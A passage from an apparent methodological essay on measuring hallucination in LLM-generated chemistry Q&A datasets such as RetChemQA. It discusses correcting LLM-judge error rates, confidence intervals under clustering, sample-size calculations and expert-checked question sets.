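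Under the condition Lee and colleagues derive for when a judge is worth using, a judge with the same specificity would have to catch about 64% of errors. The final version of QAutoEval may have been close to that. An alternative, PPI++, starts from the human count and uses the judge only to adjust it, giving a poor judge less weight. In this example it would reduce the margin from 2 points to about 1.8, a small improvement for running four models on 252 papers.

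### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the human-labelled sample as on the rest of the data. Lee and colleagues show that, if this holds, the correction works even when errors are more common in one than in the other. This helps with a dataset like RetChemQA, because people can measure the catch rates on papers with unusually many errors.

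But the non-TP catch rate covers three labels, and a judge may find some easier than others. In the paper where the first vote failed, all nine non-TP pairs were TN, compared with only 7% of the non-TP pairs in the 252 papers. A catch rate measured on those nine pairs might not apply to the 252 papers. To correct a hallucination rate, an evaluator would also need two other catch rates, one for out-of-context pairs (TN and FN) and one for in-context pairs (TP and FP). The published tables don't provide these because they combine FP with TN and FN.

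The assumption can also fail when an evaluator reuses a judge for a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of catch rates made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers (*J* = 0.38) than Gemma's (*J* = 0.09), so the same correction couldn't suit both. Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models. For RetChemQA, catch rates measured on GPT-4 Turbo's pairs may therefore not hold for pairs written by Claude or Gemini.

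The human labels also have to be correct. In the review of 523 pairs, 30 disagreements were resolved in the agent's favour, and all 30 had been counted against it. If those were typical, the published catch rates are too low, and a correction based on those rates could overstate the share of errors.

Rare errors cause a more basic problem, because measuring sensitivity requires a reasonable number of them. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend films and products, had too few labels to measure specificity well. For one film collection, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that flagged nothing in a batch where people had confirmed 23 defects. Correction can't help there, because the formula gives zero or less whatever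 the true share of defects is. The first version of QAutoEval would have had the same problem with the paper it labelled entirely TP.

The method is more convincing when the judge is accurate and the labelled sample contains many examples of each label. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. The judge correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs of comments and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so *J* was 0.84. The study carried the uncertainty in both rates through to the final estimate.

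### Newer judges

The four models in QAutoEval are 2024 versions, and their developers have replaced all of them. No published study appears to have tested a newer judge on RetChemQA's four labels, so the catch rates above are the best available estimates for this task, but they probably don't reflect what current models could do.

Newer judges have done well on related tasks in chemistry. In *AskChem* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro judged how relevant cited papers were to a question and agreed with experts on 93 of 100 labels. *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs* (2026) had a model check data extracted from papers on breaking down PET plastic. People agreed with its verdict on 96 of 112 records. The sample included 49 records that both the model and a simpler automatic checker had accepted, and all 49 were correct. This suggests that few errors get through when both checkers accept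 a record.

Neither result gives the share of errors caught, and relevance is easier to judge than whether a question-answer pair came from the paper. Measuring that share on RetChemQA would be fairly cheap, because the human labels already exist and running the old judges cost about $1.50–2 per paper. Rampal and colleagues advise running the judges at least three times because their labels vary. Someone repeating the test with current models would also need chemists to recheck the disagreements without knowing which label came from the model, since some of the models' apparent mistakes would again be human errors.

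## Rare errors, clustered papers and the uncertainty of a rate

Checking only part of a dataset leaves uncertainty in the rate, even with a perfect judge. Chemists labelled about a tenth of RetChemQA, and a different tenth would have given somewhat different rates. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) deals with this by treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population. The published rate is then an estimate of the rate in that population, and it needs a margin of error.

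The usual margin is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independent pairs, the textbook formula is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate.

### A small denominator

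The capture rate is less certain than the hallucination rate because it is calculated from only the out-of-context pairs. In the set of 252 papers, there are 141 of these, while the hallucination rate is based on 5,143 pairs. The 50% capture rate that Shi and colleagues report for Claude and Gemini is even less certain, because it could represent anything from one pair captured out of two to four out of eight.

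| Rate | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, hallucination rate | 141 of 5,143 | 2.7% | 2.3–3.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, capture rate | 20 of 141 | 14.2% | 9–21% |
| Claude or Gemini, capture rate | 4 of 8 | 50% | 16–84% |
| Claude or Gemini, capture rate | 1 of 2 | 50% | 1–99% |

These intervals come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses the exact probabilities of each count. The textbook formula is unreliable for small samples. For one of two it gives −19% to 119%, and for two of two it gives an interval of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated results with a known true rate. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, another method for proportions, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than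 necessary. Wilson's intervals are narrower but hardly more useful here, at 22–78% for four of eight and 9–91% for one of two.

We also need the two counts that Shi and colleagues did not report to judge whether Claude and Gemini beat GPT-4 Turbo, which captured roughly eight of 70. If all three models had the same true capture rate, four of eight would be surprising, with a probability of about 2% by Fisher's exact test, but one of two would not be, at about 24%.

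### One paper with nine captured pairs

All these intervals assume that the pairs are independent, but about 20 pairs come from each paper. A badly extracted PDF or an unusual subject can affect many of them at once.

One of the seven papers that Rampal and colleagues used to tune their automated judge has nine captured pairs, almost half the number found in all 252 papers in the final test. They describe the 252 as randomly selected but don't say whether they left out those seven, so any estimate of this one paper's effect has to cover both possibilities.

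| Pairs counted | Captured / out of context | Capture rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 252 papers | 20 / 141 | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| If they exclude the paper: add it | 29 / 150 | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| If they include the paper: remove it | 11 / 132 | 8.3% | 2.6% |

One paper can move the capture rate by five or six points while barely changing the hallucination rate.

The original results suggest that the 252 papers exclude the seven tuning papers. The capture rate of 21.7% over 265 papers corresponds to about 33 of 152 pairs, assuming the same number of pairs per paper. If the 252 papers are a subset of the 265, the other 13 contributed about 13 captured pairs and almost no uncaptured ones. That would be odd for 13 ordinary papers, but the seven tuning papers have ten captured pairs and no uncaptured ones. Leaving them out would explain most of the drop from 21.7% to 14.2%. The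 counts don't match exactly, so the researchers may also have revised a few labels.

### A standard error for clustered pairs

Miller adjusts the standard error for questions that come in groups. Let *s* be 1 for an out-of-context pair and 0 for any other, let *r* be the overall rate, and let *N* be the total number of pairs. The adjusted standard error is:

SE = √[SE₀² + (1/*N*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *r*)(*s*ⱼ − *r*)]

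SE₀ is the ordinary standard error. The sum covers every combination of two different pairs *i* and *j* from the same paper, counted in both orders. When both are out of context, the product is positive and the standard error grows.

A quicker calculation gives the same result. For each paper, subtract the number of out-of-context pairs expected at the overall rate from the actual number, and square the difference. Add the squares for all papers, take the square root and divide by *N*. This also works when papers have different numbers of pairs, which matters here because GPT-4 Turbo didn't always write 20 and wrote only ten in one output that Shi and colleagues reproduce.

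The table applies this to the 252 papers, with invented arrangements of the 141 out-of-context pairs. The hallucination rate is 2.7% in every row.

| Where the out-of-context pairs are | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary formula, ignoring papers | 0.23 points | 2.3–3.2% |
| Three each in 47 papers | 0.36 points | 2.0–3.4% |
| Ten each in 14 papers, one elsewhere | 0.71 points | 1.4–4.1% |
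| Twenty each in 7 papers, one elsewhere | 1.01 points | 0.8–4.7% |

Real tests show a similar range. Miller calculated ordinary and adjusted standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with grouped questions. The adjusted error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and three times on DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the values in templates for test questions and found that a small subset of values caused most of the failures.

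The same calculation works for the capture rate, with captured pairs as the 1s and only out-of-context pairs in the total. If we add the paper with nine captured pairs to the 252, the capture rate is 19.3%, with an ordinary standard error of 3.2 points. The new paper's term alone gives a standard error of 4.8 points, before counting any clustering in the other papers, so the margin of error is at least 9 points either way.

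Evaluators can also resample whole papers. A program draws papers at random with replacement until it has as many as the original sample, recalculates the rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these rates. *MisleadQA* (2026) does this with 10,000 resamples of 489 source groups, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does it from a table of results.

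Both methods need a reasonable number of papers, because they give margins that are too small when there are few groups (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026). Only papers with at least one out-of-context pair count towards a capture rate. *MisleadQA* only includes models with at least 20 source groups in its statistical analysis. Claude and Gemini would not meet that requirement on the single-hop task, because each has fewer than ten out-of-context pairs and therefore fewer than ten papers that count.

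Some differences are too large for clustering to explain. GPT-4 Turbo's capture rate was 22% on single-hop pairs and 84% on multi-hop pairs. Even if clustering tripled both standard errors, the gap would still be about five standard errors wide, so either the model or the labelling must have differed between the two sets. The gap between the hallucination rates, 2.8% and 5.5%, is less certain, because it is about six ordinary standard errors wide but only about two if clustering triples them.

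### 2.8% or 7.4%

The same GPT-4 Turbo output has a single-hop hallucination rate of 2.8% over 265 papers and 7.4% over the 50 papers that Shi and colleagues used. If the smaller sample contained about 1,000 independent pairs, 7.4% would be almost nine standard errors above 2.8%, a difference that chance would practically never produce.

Shi and colleagues reused the RetChemQA labels, so their 50 papers are presumably among the 265. If so, less than a fifth of the papers contain nearly half of the out-of-context pairs, and the rate in the other 215 papers is a little under 2%.

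Clustering makes such a result more likely, but probably still unlikely. In the most extreme case, seven papers would contain nearly all the out-of-context pairs, with 20 each. A random sample of 50 papers would then have to include at least four of the seven to reach 7.4%, which would happen about once in 40 samples.

A better explanation may be that the 50 papers don't represent the whole collection. Shi and colleagues describe them as randomly selected, but according to their supplement, the single-hop sample includes none from the American Chemical Society. That publisher accounts for about half of RetChemQA's papers, so a random draw would include about 25. If GPT-4 Turbo wrote more out-of-context questions for other publishers' papers, the sample would have a high rate however carefully the chemists labelled it. This is a guess, but anyone with the released labels could test it by calculating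 the rate for each publisher.

A confidence interval doesn't cover this kind of error, because the formulas assume a random sample. The 2.8% figure is the better estimate of GPT-4 Turbo's performance on RetChemQA as a whole, since it comes from five times as many papers. The 7.4% figure is still useful for comparing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude and Gemini, because all three models read the same 50 papers.

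### Telling 3% from 5%

Suppose a chemist wants to know whether one model's hallucination rate is 3% and another's is 5%. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The number of independent pairs needed from each model is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 the chance of detection. With rates of 0.03 and 0.05:

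*n* = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.0004 ≈ 1,500

At 20 pairs per paper, that is 75 papers. If clustering multiplies the standard error by some factor, the sample has to grow by the square of that factor. Even mild clustering, with three out-of-context pairs in each affected paper, would raise the requirement to about 3,800 pairs (190 papers). With ten in each, it would be about 14,500 pairs (725 papers).

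It can therefore be better to label fewer pairs from more papers. In the case with ten errors per affected paper, labelling five random pairs from each paper would reduce the total from 14,500 pairs to about 4,200. The evaluator would need about 840 papers instead of 725, so the saving depends on how much of the work goes into reading each paper.

Comparing many models takes even more data, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant. Those gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points.

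A capture rate is harder to measure precisely. Even without clustering, an evaluator needs about 250 out-of-context pairs to measure a rate near 20% to within 5 points. GPT-4 Turbo would have to write almost 9,000 pairs to produce 250 that are out of context. A model that writes eight out-of-context pairs per 1,000 would have to write more than 30,000, and chemists would have to check them all. This method therefore becomes less practical as models get better at staying within the paper.

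### The questions behind the rate

A narrow interval is useful only if the sample comes from the population the reader cares about. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across a wider population of similar questions. It says evaluators often don't make clear which they are estimating.

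For RetChemQA, the wider population is the set of question-answer pairs that GPT-4 Turbo would write from similar papers with the same prompt. This is the right population for someone deciding whether to use the roughly 80,000 unchecked pairs, but a poor substitute for the questions a chemist would ask when trying to make a crystal.

The model could skip a confusing table and ask about a temperature given in the paper's abstract. Rampal and colleagues report that the model rated only about a quarter of the single-hop questions as hard and most of the true-or-false questions as easy. A chemist has less freedom to choose questions, and one whose crystals won't grow needs to know why, even if the answer is spread over three supplements or isn't there at all.

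The mix of questions can greatly change a model's overall error rate. Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 2% of questions that ask for a value from a recipe and 20% of questions that compare several recipes. If 90% of the questions ask for a single value, it gets 3.8% wrong. If only half do, it gets 11% wrong, although it is no worse at either kind of question. Checking another 10,000 questions from the easier mix would make the 3.8% more precise but would not move it closer to 11%.

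The difference could also go the other way. A chemist may ask clear questions about familiar procedures, while a model required to write 20 questions may produce odd ones. Because RetChemQA's hallucination rate depends only on where the questions come from, an evaluator using a chemist's questions would also need to report wrong answers and abstentions.

### Expert-checked and negative questions

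Experts can instead check every question before it is used in a test. *ChemLit-QA* (Wellawatte, Guo and Lederbauer, 2025) reports a chemistry dataset of more than 1,000 entries, each with a question, an answer and the passage that supports it. GPT-4 Turbo generated the entries, a program filtered them, and chemists then evaluated them. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the source papers came from ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server, and counts about 700 additional multi-hop pairs.

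ChemLit-QA is much smaller than RetChemQA, which has 89,551 question-answer pairs, but it is better suited to comparing models. Expert review should remove most of the out-of-context questions and wrong answers that would distort a model's score. Every model also answers the same questions, so an evaluator can compare the models question by question. Miller recommends this because models tend to do poorly on the same questions, and the comparison cancels out some of that shared variation. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, telling error rates of 3% and 5% apart takes about 770 questions instead of 1,500 per model. RetChemQA's method only allows models to be compared paper by paper, because each model writes different questions.

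The chemists could reject bad questions from GPT-4 Turbo, but their review didn't add the questions the model hadn't generated. The same limitation applies to ChemComp, a set of 1,188 multi-hop chemistry questions that Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues generated automatically from recent papers and refined with expert feedback.

Wellawatte and colleagues also provide ChemLit-QA-neg, a set of negative examples for testing hallucination detection. Negative questions avoid the problem of a small denominator because the evaluator decides how many to include. If a model declines 100 of 200 questions that have no answer in the text, its abstention rate is 50% with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 34 points if it declines four of eight. But the evaluator also decides how difficult the questions are, and SQuAD 2.0 showed that models detect crude negative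 questions much more easily than plausible ones. The evaluator chooses the proportion of negative questions too, so that proportion can't show how often a chemist will ask something that a paper doesn't answer.

To estimate that, an evaluator would have to collect questions from chemists who haven't yet read the papers. The 120 questions that Martin-Boyle and colleagues collected don't qualify, because the scientists asked about their own papers. Even 120 suitable questions would be a small sample. If a model answered six of them wrongly, the estimated error rate would be 5%, with an interval from about 2% to 11% before accounting for clustering.
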